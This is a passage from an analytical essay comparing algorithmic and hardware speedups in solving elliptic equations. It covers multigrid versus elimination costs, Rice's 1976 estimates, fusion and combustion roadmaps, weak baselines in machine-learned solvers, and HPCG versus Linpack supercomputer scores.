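The work on the coarse grids adds very little. Halving the number of points per side divides the number of points by eight, so the total relative to the finest grid is

1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + … = 8/7

A V-cycle thus takes only about 14% more arithmetic than the passes on the finest grid. It typically reduces the error by a factor of about ten for any n. Reducing the error by a factor of n² from an arbitrary guess would still take a number of cycles proportional to log n, so the total arithmetic would be proportional to n³ log n.

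Full multigrid removes the logarithm by starting with a better guess. It solves the equations on the coarsest grid first, interpolates the solution to the next grid, runs one V-cycle there, and continues to the finest. The rod with ends at 0 and 100 degrees shows the effect. With only the midpoint on the coarse grid, its temperature is the average of the ends, 50. Interpolation gives 25 and 75 for the points on either side, which is already the solution, whereas plain averaging was still some way off after three passes. (This works perfectly only because the temperature along the rod is a straight line.)

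The starting values on each new grid are about as accurate as the previous grid allowed. Halving the spacing makes the grid's own error four times smaller, so the solver has to reduce the error by only a modest factor, and one V-cycle is enough. The work in the V-cycles on the coarser grids also forms a geometric series, so all the V-cycles together take 8/7 × 8/7, or about 1.3, times the work of the passes on the finest grid, and the total is proportional to n³.

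SCaLeS attributes all the gains in the table to one property of the equation. Charges in one region have a very smooth influence on the potential in a separate region, so a computer can represent that influence accurately with few numbers. Elimination makes no use of this smoothness, and multigrid uses nearly all of it.

### The match depends on the size of the grid

The algorithmic gain of n⁴ equals the hardware gain of 2²⁴ only because the comparison uses a grid with n = 64 points per side. The algorithmic gain is 2²⁰ at n = 32, 2²⁸ at n = 128 and 2⁴⁰ at n = 1,024. The hardware gain stays at 24 doublings, because a faster machine speeds up a small problem about as much as a large one. The algorithmic share of the total doublings rises from 45% at n = 32 to 63% at n = 1,024.

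According to a chart caption in the U.S. Department of Energy report, the algorithmic gain depends on problem size and matters more than the hardware gain on larger problems. A grid with 64 points per side was modest for 2003. The supernova modellers used 512 points per side, for which an n⁴ gain would be 2³⁶ and the algorithmic share 60%. If anything, the chosen example understated the algorithmic gains in the largest simulations.

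The hardware and algorithmic gains also reinforce each other. In the same running time, a machine 2²⁴ times faster can handle about 11 times as many grid points per side with elimination, whose operation count grows as n⁷, and 256 times as many with multigrid. For anyone who wanted finer grids, most of the benefit of 36 years of hardware progress therefore depended on using multigrid.

### Constant factors

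Including constant factors reduces the gain. In *Multi-level adaptive solutions to boundary-value problems*, Brandt (1977) gave the work of solving Poisson's equation with multigrid as 40 additions and shifts per unknown, where a shift multiplies or divides by a power of two. Later papers measured work in evaluations of the residual over the whole grid. In *Barriers to Achieving Textbook Multigrid Efficiency (TME) in CFD*, Brandt (1998) reserved the term "textbook multigrid efficiency" for solvers that take less than ten times the operation count of the equations themselves. In *HPGMG 1.0*, Adams, Brown and colleagues (2014) put the work of full multigrid at about ten residual calculations.

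Computing a residual on the cube takes about eight flops per point, so full multigrid takes roughly 80n³ flops, compared with 2n⁷ for elimination. The gain is therefore n⁴/40 rather than n⁴. At n = 64 it is about 420,000, or 18.7 doublings. Hardware contributed 24 doublings, so the algorithmic share falls from 50% to 44%. The factor of 40 removes 5.3 doublings at every grid size, so it matters less as the grid gets finer.

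The figure of 420,000 is also below the "more than a million" in SCaLeS. With these constants, the figure exceeds a million once the grid has about 80 points per side.

Flop counts somewhat overstate multigrid's gain over elimination. Elimination spends most of its time multiplying blocks of numbers, which a modern processor can do with few memory accesses. In the Illinois answers, the advantage over less compact operations is one to two orders of magnitude. Multigrid does little arithmetic on each number it fetches. If elimination ran ten times more flops per second than multigrid, the gain in running time at n = 64 would be about 42,000 and the share 39%. The penalty would have been smaller on the machines of 1984, because processor speeds have since grown faster than memory speeds.

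Johnson (2013), in *Where Has HPC's Math Gone?*, raises a related objection to multiplying the two gains. The gains multiply only if algorithm and machine are independent, but he notes that programmers have often gone back to simpler, slower solvers when a more complicated kind of computer arrived. The main example is parallel machines, which affect multigrid more than most methods.

### The 1947 baseline

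Banded elimination was a weak baseline even for 1947, because repeated averaging was already an established technique. The engineer Richard Southwell published a version of it for calculating stresses in frameworks in 1935 and a book on its use in engineering in 1940. He worked by hand and could choose where to correct next, instead of making fixed passes as a computer program would.

On the cube, even the slowest version of averaging takes fewer flops than elimination's 2n⁷ once n exceeds 4. *CS556 Iterative Methods Homework 2* gives about 30n⁵ flops for reducing the error by a factor of a million. At n = 64, averaging takes 32 billion flops, about 270 times fewer than elimination. Relative to this version of averaging, full multigrid's gain is 0.375n², or roughly 1,500 at n = 64, and the algorithmic share is 31%. These figures slightly overstate multigrid's advantage, because a factor of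 a million is a stricter standard than the grid's accuracy requires.

The table compares the three ways of counting, always against 24 hardware doublings. All the shares are arithmetic from the costs above.

| n | Gain, no constants | Share | Gain, with constants | Share | Gain over simple averaging | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.0 million | 45% | 26,000 | 38% | 380 | 26% |
| 64 | 16.8 million | 50% | 420,000 | 44% | 1,500 | 31% |
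| 128 | 270 million | 54% | 6.7 million | 49% | 6,100 | 34% |
| 1,024 | 1.1 trillion | 63% | 27 billion | 59% | 390,000 | 44% |

Elimination has some advantages as the starting point. It always gives an answer and needs no judgement about when to stop. It also splits into a long first stage, which depends only on the grid, and a much shorter second stage of about 4n⁵ flops, which depends on the charge. A simulation that solves Poisson's equation thousands of times on one grid does the first stage only once, so the relevant gain is again proportional to n², about 200 at n = 64. The n⁴ gain applies only to someone who solves the equation once.

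The hardware side of the comparison is more robust. Keyes's 24 doublings come from an assumed rate of one every 18 months, not from data on actual machines. But the rated speeds of the IBM 701 of 1955 and the Cray-1A of 1978 imply a doubling every 16 months. From the IBM 701 to the first machine to reach 10⁹ flops per second, in 1988, the rate is one every 20 months. Over 36 years these rates give 27 and 22 doublings, which would put the algorithmic share at n = 64, ignoring constant factors, between 47% and 53%.

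Some later accounts overstate the algorithmic gain relative to the hardware gain. Adams and colleagues cite SCaLeS as saying that algorithms brought nine orders of magnitude while hardware brought "a mere 3", but the SCaLeS passage on Poisson's equation describes the two gains as comparable. Keyes's 2008 talk does include a nine-to-three split, but as a forecast for fusion simulation.

### The Fourier solvers that the table omits

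The table has no entries between 1950 and 1971, but the number of steps needed to solve this problem fell almost to its final level in the 1960s. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which splits n data points into waves in about n log n steps instead of the direct method's n². The same year, Roger Hockney published a Poisson solver based on Fourier analysis.

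Sine waves are useful here because Poisson's equation can be solved for each one separately. If the potential is a sine wave in each direction, the charge that produces it is the same wave multiplied by a known number. The solver breaks the charge into sine waves, divides the strength of each wave by its known number, and adds the waves back together to get the potential.

A fast transform of n real values takes about 2.5n log₂n flops. The cube has n² lines of points in each of three directions, and the solver transforms each line forwards and back, for a total of about 15n³ log₂n flops. That is 90 flops per point at n = 64 and 150 at n = 1,024. Full multigrid takes about 80 per point whatever the value of n, so even at n = 1,024 it saves less than a factor of two. *Multigrid Methods for Boundary Value Problems*, a section of the textbook *Numerical Recipes*, gives the cost as proportional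 to N log N for the "rapid" direct solvers and to N for multigrid, where N is the number of unknowns.

The omission is defensible because Fourier solvers need a simple shape, such as a box, and an equation whose coefficients do not vary from place to place. Most simulations involve irregular shapes and materials with varying properties, which multigrid can also handle. However, the figure of 16.8 million is for the plain Poisson equation on a cube, where Fourier solvers do work. Nearly all the gain on that problem had come by 1965, and the cube is the wrong example for measuring gains on elliptic equations in general.

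The Illinois author timed several solvers on a 2017 laptop. The fastest was closely related to the Fourier solver, but it multiplies by matrices of sine waves directly instead of using the fast transform. Conjugate gradients was slower, and simple averaging was slower still. The tests did not include multigrid, but they confirm that few methods are faster than specialised solvers on this problem.

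### The lower bound and the choice of years

Any algorithm that solves Poisson's equation on a cube needs at least about n³ operations, because it must write down the potential at n³ points. Full multigrid reaches this bound up to a constant factor, so later algorithms could improve only that constant.

The 1984 date comes from Brandt's guide to multigrid techniques, but the method is older. In 1977, Brandt had already reported computational work proportional to the number of unknowns, and he cited papers on the idea by the Soviet mathematicians Radii Fedorenko, from 1961 and 1964, and Nikolai Bakhvalov, from 1966. Ending the comparison in 1977 instead of 1984 removes about five hardware doublings and raises the algorithmic share by about five percentage points.

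Choosing other years has a much larger effect. The next table uses n = 64, operation counts with their constants, and one hardware doubling every 18 months. The period from 1947 to 1984 is 37 years, or 24.7 doublings, which Keyes rounded down to 24.

| Period | Change of method | Algorithmic gain | Hardware doublings | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1950 | Elimination to over-relaxation | 39,000 | 2 | 88% |
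| 1947–1965 | Elimination to Fourier solver | 370,000 | 12 | 61% |
| 1947–1977 | Elimination to multigrid | 420,000 | 20 | 48% |
| 1947–1984 | Elimination to multigrid | 420,000 | 24.7 | 43% |
| 1950–1984 | Over-relaxation to multigrid | 11 | 22.7 | 13% |
| 1947–2022 | Elimination to multigrid | 420,000 | 50 | 27% |
| 1984–2022 | None | 1 | 25.3 | 0% |

Most of the algorithmic gain came between 1947 and 1950. Over the next 34 years, better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a problem of this size by a factor of only about 11, while hardware improved by a factor of several million. Algorithms appear to have kept pace with Moore's Law for 36 years because the trend line is drawn through a few points, the first of which is a method that was already worse than its rivals.

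The gains after 1950 are much larger on a finer grid. At n = 1,024, multigrid takes about 280 times fewer flops than over-relaxation, and the algorithmic share from 1950 to 1984 is 26%. The share also depends on grid size after 1984. For a fixed grid of 64 points per side, hardware progress reduces the algorithmic share to 27% by 2022. If the grid instead grew with the machines, so that a multigrid solution always took the same time, it would have about 22,000 points per side by 2022. The share, measured against elimination on that grid, would then be 51%, so it would have risen after 1984 without any improvement to the algorithm. Nobody would run elimination on a grid that size, but much of the original 16.8 million-fold gain is also measured against a calculation that nobody would run.

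Young's over-relaxation method looks like ingenuity under pressure, as the compute-scarcity hypothesis predicts. It arrived when computers were tiny and saved computation immediately on the grids they could handle. Multigrid better fits Hanson's account of methods waiting for larger machines. By the flop counts above, it needs less computation than over-relaxation only when the grid has more than about 11 points per side. A computer of the early 1950s held a few thousand numbers in its fast memory, enough for a cube with about 16 points per side. On that grid, multigrid would have been less than twice as fast and much harder to program. It came into widespread use more than a decade after Fedorenko's papers, and by then machines had grown large enough for its advantage to matter.

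The lack of progress after 1984 is weak evidence for or against either account. The work full multigrid requires is proportional to the number of grid points, which is the mathematical minimum, so no amount of pressure could have reduced the complexity further. Even an impossible solver that used one flop per grid point would need only 80 times fewer flops than full multigrid, and hardware that doubles in speed every 18 months provides the same speedup in less than ten years.

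## Harder problems: general elliptic equations, fusion and combustion

Poisson's equation on a cube is an unusually easy elliptic problem because the boundary lines up with the grid and the coefficients are constant. Engineers modeling a furnace or a fusion reactor have neither advantage. John Rice, a computer scientist at Purdue University, estimated how much algorithms for both kinds of problem had improved over the first three decades of computing.

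### Rice's estimates for 1945 to 1975

Rice (1976), in *Algorithmic Progress in Solving Partial Differential Equations*, traced the methods for solving Poisson's equation on a square or cube, and a general elliptic equation, with coefficients that vary from place to place, in a region with curved boundaries. For both problems he wanted the solution to within 0.1% and assumed that it was smooth, with few oscillations. He counted the multiplications required and converted them to time at 100,000 per second, his figure for an average large computer of 1975. Such a computer did about nine other operations, such as additions and memory accesses, for every multiplication.

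| Problem | Estimated gain, 1945–1975 | Conjectured further gain, 1975–1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson, two dimensions | 800 | 3 |
| Poisson, three dimensions | 50,000 | 3 |
| General elliptic, two dimensions | 360,000 | 500 |
| General elliptic, three dimensions | 12 billion | 25,000 |

Rice pointed out that the 12 billion exceeds the gain from hardware over the same period, from desk calculators to the IBM 360/65.

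Rice's Poisson gain of 50,000 is far below Keyes's 16.8 million, partly because he chose a stronger baseline. He listed both elimination and repeated averaging for 1945, and measured the three-dimensional gain from averaging, which took 437 million multiplications on his grid of 30 points per side, compared with 22 billion for elimination. The newest method in his comparison was a direct solver from 1964 that needed 8,200 multiplications. Rice marked this solver as analysed in theory but not tested in practice.

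### How a better formula shrinks the grid

Only part of this gain came from a better solver. On the same 30-point grid, the 1964 solver takes 1.6 million multiplications, about 270 times fewer than averaging. The remaining factor of about 200 came from a more accurate formula, which needs only 8 points per side.

To solve Poisson's equation, a computer has to estimate how sharply the solution curves at each grid point. The standard formula adds the values on either side, subtracts twice the value at the point itself, and divides by the square of the grid spacing, h. At the top of a sine wave, for example, the exact answer is −1. The formula gives −0.919 when h is 1 and −0.979 when h is 0.5, so halving the spacing cuts the error nearly fourfold, from 8.1% to 2.1%. The formula is called second-order because its error is roughly proportional to h².

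Since the first error is about four times the second, combining the two estimates can nearly cancel the errors. Four times the second estimate minus the first, all divided by three, is −0.9993, which is off by only 0.07%. The combined formula still uses the grid with a spacing of 0.5, but it includes points two places away as well as one. It is fourth-order, so halving the spacing divides the error by about 16. To match its accuracy here, the second-order formula would need a spacing about 5.5 times finer, or about 170 times as many points in three dimensions.

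Rice assumed that an accuracy of 0.1% requires 800 points per side with a first-order method, 30 with a second-order method, 12 with a third-order method and 8 with a fourth-order one. On a cube, the totals are 512 million, 27,000, 1,728 and 512 points.

These savings depend on a smooth solution. In a flame the temperature jumps across a thin front, and a high-order formula has no advantage until the grid is fine enough to resolve the jump. High-order formulas also produce equations that are harder to solve. According to the second volume of SCaLeS, which the U.S. Department of Energy published in 2004, the coefficients lose a sign pattern that helps multigrid codes choose their coarse grids. The gains from better formulas and better solvers therefore don't always multiply.

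Rice's list does not include multigrid, although Fedorenko had published the idea more than a decade earlier. Including it would have made little difference to these estimates, since multigrid needs less computation than over-relaxation only on grids with more than about 11 points per side. A fourth-order formula can reach 0.1% accuracy on a grid so small that the choice of solver hardly matters. Multigrid is useful when the solution has a lot of fine detail or the user wants much greater accuracy.

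### Where the 12 billion comes from

The largest estimate depends almost entirely on what Rice assumed about curved boundaries. A square grid does not line up with a curve, and a crude treatment of the points near it makes the whole calculation only first-order accurate (the error is proportional to the grid spacing), however good the formula elsewhere. Rice assumed that people in 1945 would have used such a treatment, which requires 800 points per side. With elimination, his formula gives 4.7 × 10²⁰ multiplications, which would take about 150 million years on his 1975 computer.

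Rice's entry for 1960 uses a second-order treatment of the boundary with the same elimination method. The grid has 30 points per side, and the calculation takes 22 days. This change alone accounts for a factor of about 2.4 billion, or 93% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Rice acknowledged that "much, if not most" of the gain came from second-order methods, and that the techniques were "latent in 1945". Mathematicians had already published some second-order formulas for boundaries, but he thought it very unlikely that anyone would have used them.

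Rice also listed no iterative methods for this problem before 1955, although he listed averaging as a 1945 method for Poisson's equation. The table shows how the gain, calculated from Rice's formulas, changes with other assumptions about 1945. Rice gave no figure for the hardware gain, so the shares assume a factor of a million, which is right if a person with a desk calculator needed ten seconds for each multiplication.

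| Assumed method in 1945 | Multiplications | Gain by 1975 | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order boundary, elimination | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 12 billion | 63% |
| First-order boundary, iteration | 5.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 million | 51% |
| Second-order boundary, elimination | 2.0 × 10¹¹ | 5 | 10% |

Rice acknowledged that the evidence was weak. He labelled every entry for the general problem after 1945 hypothetical, meaning that such a calculation was possible at the time and that somebody had probably done one successfully. He also said that his "typical" problem was very rare. He added that many practitioners doubted that second-order methods were better than first-order ones on complex problems, and that even more were sceptical of fourth-order methods.

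His forecast of a further 25,000-fold gain by 1985 relied heavily on fourth-order methods, including one he was developing with his colleague Robert Lynch, which he expected to cut the three-dimensional calculation from four days to six minutes. But nearly three decades later, many of the methods in real fluid-dynamics applications were still at most second-order, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Much of the forecast gain probably did not arrive on time, at least in fluid dynamics.

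The delay in adopting second-order boundaries is evidence against the idea that scarce computing power prompts better methods. By Rice's operation counts, which ignore memory limits, the IBM 701 that the US weather services installed in 1955 would have needed about 290 years to solve the two-dimensional problem with a first-order boundary and about 20 hours with a second-order one. Its users had a strong reason to adopt the better formula immediately, yet Rice dates the change to 1960. That date is a guess, so the evidence is weak. The three-dimensional problem fits Hanson's account better. It would have taken the IBM 701 more than 60 years even with the second-order formula, so the formula was of no practical use there until machines improved.

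### Effective speed in combustion and fusion codes

A simulation of a flame or a plasma solves many coupled equations over thousands of time steps, and researchers keep changing which equations they include, so it is hard to find one problem that stayed the same for decades. The second volume of SCaLeS instead plots "effective speed" against time, with one chart for combustion and another for magnetic fusion. Effective speed seems to mean the speed a computer running the old algorithm would need to match the new one. If a machine runs at 10¹² flops per second and a new method cuts the work 100-fold, the effective speed is 10¹⁴ flops per second.

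The caption to the combustion chart describes the gains from algorithms as comparable to those from hardware, if not larger. The fusion caption credits both without ranking them. Keyes (2012), in *Missing Mathematics for Extreme-scale CFD*, reproduced the combustion chart, whose vertical axis runs from 10⁹ to 10¹⁹ effective flops per second. Japan's Earth Simulator, one of the fastest machines when the report came out, ran at 4 × 10¹³ flops per second, so any point in the upper half of the chart is there because of algorithms.

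The low-Mach-number method is one of the algorithmic steps marked on the chart. In a laboratory flame, the gas moves much more slowly than sound. A simple time-stepping method must use steps shorter than the time sound takes to cross one grid cell, or its errors grow without limit. If the gas moves at 1% of the speed of sound, it crosses only a hundredth of a cell in each step. Removing sound waves from the equations allows steps roughly 100 times longer and hardly affects the answer for this kind of flame. But the computer must then solve an elliptic equation for the pressure at every step, so much of the gain depends on a fast elliptic solver.

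Another step is adaptive mesh refinement, which uses a fine grid only where the solution changes sharply, such as at the flame front. According to the U.S. Department of Energy report, this reduced the operation count of one methane flame simulation by a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the Mach number. In his 2008 talk, Keyes gave a speedup of 10,000 for what appears to be the same kind of simulation. The larger figure may include other improvements or assume a different baseline. Because the two estimates differ by at least a factor of 100, the algorithmic part of an effective-speed chart is reliable to no better than a couple of orders of magnitude.

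The gain also grows with grid size. With N points per side, a simple time-stepping method on a uniform grid takes work proportional to N⁴, while the adaptive code's work grew at a rate between N³ and N⁴.

Combustion researchers could easily have used more compute. The report estimates that, compared with a minimal description of methane chemistry, propane would take 24 times as much work and heptane, a stand-in for diesel fuel, about 360 times as much. More realistic turbulence could multiply the work by another 1,000. The report argued for more funding, so its authors had a reason to emphasise these needs. But the chemistry factors follow from the number of substances and reactions in each fuel's chemistry, and they support the view that compute was the binding constraint in this field.

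### A roadmap with nine orders of magnitude from algorithms

The most ambitious claim for algorithms concerns ITER, an international fusion reactor in southern France that uses a magnetic field to confine hot plasma in a ring-shaped device called a tokamak. *Taking on the ITER Challenge, Scientists Look to Innovative Algorithms, Petascale Computers* (Sipics, 2006) reported Keyes's estimate that simulating one typical experiment with the most common algorithms would take about 10²⁴ flops, or about 113 years on IBM's BlueGene/L, the fastest computer at the time. Keyes expected better algorithms to reduce the work to 10¹⁵ flops, which the same computer could do in under four seconds.

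Keyes and Stephen Jardin, a physicist at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, drew up a roadmap showing where a total speedup of up to 12 orders of magnitude could come from over the following decade.

| Source of speedup | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Faster and more efficient processors | 1.5 |
| More processors working in parallel | 1.5 |
| Adaptive grids | 4 |
| Implicit time steps | 3 |
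| Higher-order formulas | 1 |
| Grids that follow the magnetic field | 1 |

The first two rows are hardware, so Keyes gave the score as hardware 3, software 9.

The roadmap attributes four orders of magnitude to adaptive grids because less than 1% of ITER's volume needs the finest grid and the rest can manage with a resolution about 100 times coarser. If "100 times coarser" means in each direction, a uniform fine grid has a million points for every point of a uniform coarse grid. Refining 1% of the volume in all three directions leaves about 10,000 points for every coarse one, which saves only a factor of 100. Refining it in only two directions leaves about 100 and saves a factor of 10,000, which matches the roadmap. Keyes said that refinement might be necessary in only one or two dimensions, and the estimate depends heavily on that.

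As with sound in a flame, the fastest waves in ITER's plasma are much faster than the changes physicists want to follow, by a factor of up to a million. An explicit method computes each new value directly from nearby old ones and must take steps short enough to track those waves. An implicit method solves a large system of equations for all the new values together at each step, which keeps it stable with much longer steps. In Keyes's example, an implicit step takes 1,000 times as much computation as an explicit one, but the simulation needs a million times fewer steps. The simulation therefore needs 1,000 times less computation overall, and a better linear solver would reduce it further.

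The other two items are smaller. Keyes said that for an error of about 10⁻⁴, a fourth-order method needs about 10 points in each dimension and a second-order method needs about 100. In three dimensions, the second-order method therefore needs 1,000 times as many points, but the roadmap includes only a factor of 10, presumably because each point takes more work in the fourth-order method. Grids that follow the magnetic field use fewer points along the field lines, where the plasma changes slowly. This gain probably overlaps with the one from adaptive grids, since refining in only one or two directions also takes advantage of this slow change.

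In 2004 nobody knew how to reliably combine the two largest items, adaptive grids and fully implicit time steps. The U.S. Department of Energy report says fundamental questions remained about making the combination stable and accurate. The hardware part was also optimistic. The top speed grew by about 2.2 orders of magnitude per decade, not 3, between BlueGene/L's 2.8 × 10¹⁴ flops per second in 2006 and the first machine to reach 10¹⁸ in 2022.

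Adams and colleagues treat the nine-to-three score as history, but the roadmap is a projection for a single reactor. The plasma chapter of the 2004 volume attributes past progress to both hardware and algorithms, and estimates that complete models of planned reactors would need an effective speed 100 to 10,000 times higher. So the nine orders of magnitude are almost certainly a forecast that people came to repeat as a past result. Keyes encouraged a broad reading when he told Sipics that, for any starting year in any simulation field, someone could make the case that algorithms had outpaced Moore's Law. This is probably true, given how much Rice's estimates change with the starting point, but it is not a strong argument for algorithms.

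### Measured gains from replacing solvers

Fusion researchers measured much smaller gains when they replaced the solver in a working code. Keyes's 2008 talk gives two examples involving M3D and NIMROD, the fusion codes that spent more than 90% of their running time solving linear systems.

M3D's old solver used a preconditioner that divided the grid into overlapping blocks and solved each block separately, so the number of iterations rose as the grid got finer. The replacement was algebraic multigrid, which builds its coarse levels from the coefficients of the equations and so does not need a regular grid. With it, the number of iterations no longer grew with grid size, and the code ran about five times faster.

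A faster solver speeds up only the part of the code that uses it. If solving the linear systems took exactly 90% of M3D's running time, a fivefold overall speedup means the solver became nine times faster, and even an infinitely fast solver would have made the code only ten times faster.

NIMROD made the opposite change, from an iterative solver to a direct one. The old solver was a method of the conjugate-gradient family with diagonal scaling, which is about the simplest preconditioner. The new one, SuperLU, is a parallel version of Gaussian elimination that takes advantage of the zeros in the matrix. The code ran 100 times faster in two-dimensional tests and about five times faster in three-dimensional production runs. Elimination is the slowest method in the Poisson table, but it was faster here because the systems were small, with 10,000 to 100,000 unknowns, and difficult for iterative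 methods. The 100-fold speedup is also partly due to the weakness of the old solver.

A third example is a test of the roadmap's implicit time steps on magnetic reconnection, in which field lines in a plasma break and rejoin. Replacing explicit steps with an implicit solver in a prototype code cut running time by a factor of about five. This is far below the factor of 1,000 hoped for in the roadmap. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the advantage of implicit steps should increase with the size of the device, and the prototype was much smaller than ITER.

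At a doubling every 18 months, a fivefold gain equals about three and a half years of hardware progress. This is valuable, and Keyes compared M3D's speedup to getting a next-generation computer, but it is far smaller than the factors of millions and billions in the textbook comparisons. The fusion groups compared their new solvers with the ones they had been using, at the grid sizes they actually ran, so their speedups are better estimates of what working scientists gained.

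The two solver replacements don't fit the compute-scarcity hypothesis neatly. Fusion researchers had a great deal of computer time and could have used much more, yet they kept using weak solvers until SciDAC, a U.S. Department of Energy programme, paid mathematicians to work with them. Keyes described the NIMROD solver as a scalable implementation of an old algorithm. The field had lacked people who knew the existing methods and had time to install them, and funding could provide those people.

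Solver development for fusion has continued. An undated project summary, *Developing Fast Solvers for Flagship MHD Tokamak Code M3D-C1*, describes a related code that had already adopted one part of the roadmap, fully implicit time steps. The team had replaced an approximate direct solver with multigrid in the direction that runs the long way around the ring, and had begun to develop multigrid solvers for the cross-section.

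### Machine-learned solvers and weak baselines

Recent claims of large algorithmic gains often involve machine learning. Typically, researchers run a standard solver many times, train a neural network on the results, and use the network to predict new solutions or replace a slow part of the calculation. A trained network can produce an answer quickly, so the published speedups can look impressive.

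McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 76 articles that used machine learning to solve an equation related to fluid flow and claimed to beat a standard numerical method. Of these, 60 (79%) had compared the new method with a weak baseline. Most of the claims therefore lack good support, but we can't tell from the published comparisons how many are false, because a method that beat a weak baseline might also beat a strong one.

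The Poisson solvers show how much the choice of baseline can matter. On a grid with 64 points per side, full multigrid takes about 1,500 times fewer flops than simple averaging. A neural network that needed 100 times fewer flops than averaging for the same accuracy would still need about 15 times as many as multigrid, which dates from the 1970s. An article could truthfully report this as a 100-fold speedup over "a standard iterative solver", even though multigrid would be the better choice.

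McGreivy and Hakim also found widespread reporting biases. These include outcome reporting bias, in which researchers measure several things and publish the favourable results, and publication bias, in which studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Because these biases affect the literature as a whole, even the median of all published speedups would be too high an estimate.

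Comparisons of running times can leave out the computation needed for training. If a network needs 1,000 solutions from a standard solver as training data, it saves computation only after it is used on more than 1,000 new problems, even if its predictions take no computation at all. Training may be worthwhile for an engineer who tests thousands of similar designs, but not for a physicist who wants one large simulation. The definition of the problem should therefore include the number of uses, as it should for elimination, which has a long first stage.

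## Fast solvers on the largest supercomputers

The 2003 U.S. Department of Energy report said that gains from hardware and algorithms can typically be multiplied. Johnson wrote that if machines become 1,000 times faster in a decade and algorithms keep pace, researchers could solve today's problems in a millionth of the time. The gains multiply fully only if the better algorithm speeds up as much on the new machine as the old algorithm did. On the largest supercomputers it often doesn't, because they are much better at some kinds of calculation than others.

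### Why Linpack runs near the rated speed

Linpack, the benchmark behind the TOP500 ranking, uses Gaussian elimination to solve a dense linear system, in which every equation involves every unknown. For N unknowns it takes about ⅔N³ flops on N² stored numbers. With a million unknowns, that is about 670,000 flops for every number in memory.

As in banded elimination, most of this work is multiplying square blocks. Multiplying two blocks of 500 by 500 numbers and adding the product to a third block takes 250 million flops but involves only 750,000 numbers, or about 330 flops per number. The processor can copy the blocks into its small, fast memory and work on them there while it fetches the next ones.

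Modern chips run at full speed only when a program does that much arithmetic on each number. *High-Performance Computing and Responsibly Reckless Algorithms*, a set of slides by Jack Dongarra, the computer scientist who has maintained the benchmark since the 1970s, reports that NVIDIA's B200 chip can do 40 trillion 64-bit flops per second but can fetch only 8 trillion bytes, or one trillion 64-bit numbers, per second. A program must therefore do 40 flops on each number it fetches to use the chip fully, and Linpack easily does. LineShine, the Chinese machine that took first place in June 2026, ran Linpack at 2.198 exaflops (2.198 × 10¹⁸ flops per second), about 80% of its theoretical peak, according to TOP500 (2026).

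### Why multigrid runs far below it

Computing a residual for Poisson's equation on a cube takes only about eight flops per point, far too few to use a B200's full speed. Even if the neighbouring values are already in fast memory, the chip has to read the potential and the charge at each point and write the result. Moving three numbers for every eight flops limits it to 2.7 trillion flops per second, or 7% of its peak.

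Many codes do worse because they store the coefficients of the equations. Each coefficient takes eight bytes, plus typically four for its position in the matrix, and the processor uses it for only two flops. Loading that much data per flop limits these codes to about 3% of peak speed.

For such a solver, memory bandwidth is a better guide to hardware progress than peak speed. In Dongarra's comparison, NVIDIA's earlier H200 chip has a higher 64-bit peak speed than the B200 but reads only 4.8 trillion bytes per second from memory. Multigrid could therefore run about 1.7 times faster on the B200, even though Linpack's main operation would run slower.

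Arithmetic was the expensive part of a computer when Dongarra began his benchmark, but he now calls it "over-provisioned". Adams and colleagues write that fetching the inputs for a floating-point operation now takes more energy than the operation itself.

### Scores on a sparse benchmark

TOP500 also publishes results for High-Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG), a benchmark that solves a sparse linear system with conjugate gradients, preconditioned by a simplified multigrid V-cycle. The table compares HPCG and Linpack scores for five of the largest machines. The HPCG scores are from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). The Linpack scores are from Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026), except Fugaku's, which is from Dongarra.

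| Machine | Linpack (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2,198 | 22.00 | 100 |
| El Capitan, US | 1,809 | 17.41 | 104 |
| Frontier, US | 1,353 | 14.05 | 96 |
| Aurora, US | 1,012 | 5.61 | 180 |
| Fugaku, Japan | 442 | 16.00 | 28 |

LineShine kept both of its first places in the November 2026 rankings, with unchanged scores (Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026)). Dongarra compares such machines to a racing car that could do 200 miles per hour but goes only 2.

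The ratio between Linpack and HPCG speed depends on how a machine is designed. Fugaku has a quarter of El Capitan's Linpack speed but almost the same HPCG score. Graphics processors don't fully explain the difference, because El Capitan relies on them and LineShine uses only ordinary processors, yet the two machines have about the same ratio.

HPCG also understates what a carefully written multigrid code can achieve. A matrix-free code recomputes the coefficients whenever it needs them, because arithmetic is faster than fetching them from memory. In *Efficient Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, Ulrich Rüde (2025) describes HyTeG, a matrix-free multigrid code for which his group generates optimised routines automatically. The optimisations made one routine 58 times faster on a 36-core Intel processor and brought it to about half of the chip's peak speed. That test left out communication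 between processors and used a more complex formula than the one for Poisson's equation on a cube, so it did more arithmetic on each number.

### The case for HPGMG

Adams and colleagues proposed a multigrid benchmark, HPGMG, in 2014. They argued that Linpack had been a good guide to application performance in the early 1990s, but that scientists had since moved to algorithms with less arithmetic and more data movement, so manufacturers who designed for Linpack could build machines that were worse for science. They also expected the first machine to reach an exaflop to do so by brute force, and worried that celebrating the milestone would undercut research on the harder problems. Frontier was the first to reach it, and its score on the HPCG benchmark is about 1% of its Linpack score. They were right about the mismatch, but these scores don't measure whether research suffered.

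HPGMG solves an elliptic equation with varying coefficients on a cubic grid, using one application of full multigrid, and scores a machine by the number of equations it solves per second. A score in flops per second would reward an algorithm that did more arithmetic to reach the same answer. Linpack avoids this problem because its rules fix the number of flops credited for a given number of equations. HPCG fixes the algorithm, so its scores are comparable between machines, but a faster way of solving the equations can't raise them.

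A benchmark that counts solved equations needs a definition of "solved", because full multigrid stops once the remaining solver error is about as large as the error from approximating the problem on a grid. HPGMG uses a problem with a known answer and measures the error on each successive grid. The equations count as solved if the error falls about fourfold each time the grid spacing halves, as it should for a second-order formula.

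Adams and colleagues also wanted a test that nobody could win by adding a lot of one component, such as arithmetic units. Full multigrid suits this purpose because it also tests the network connecting the processors.

### Communication on coarse grids

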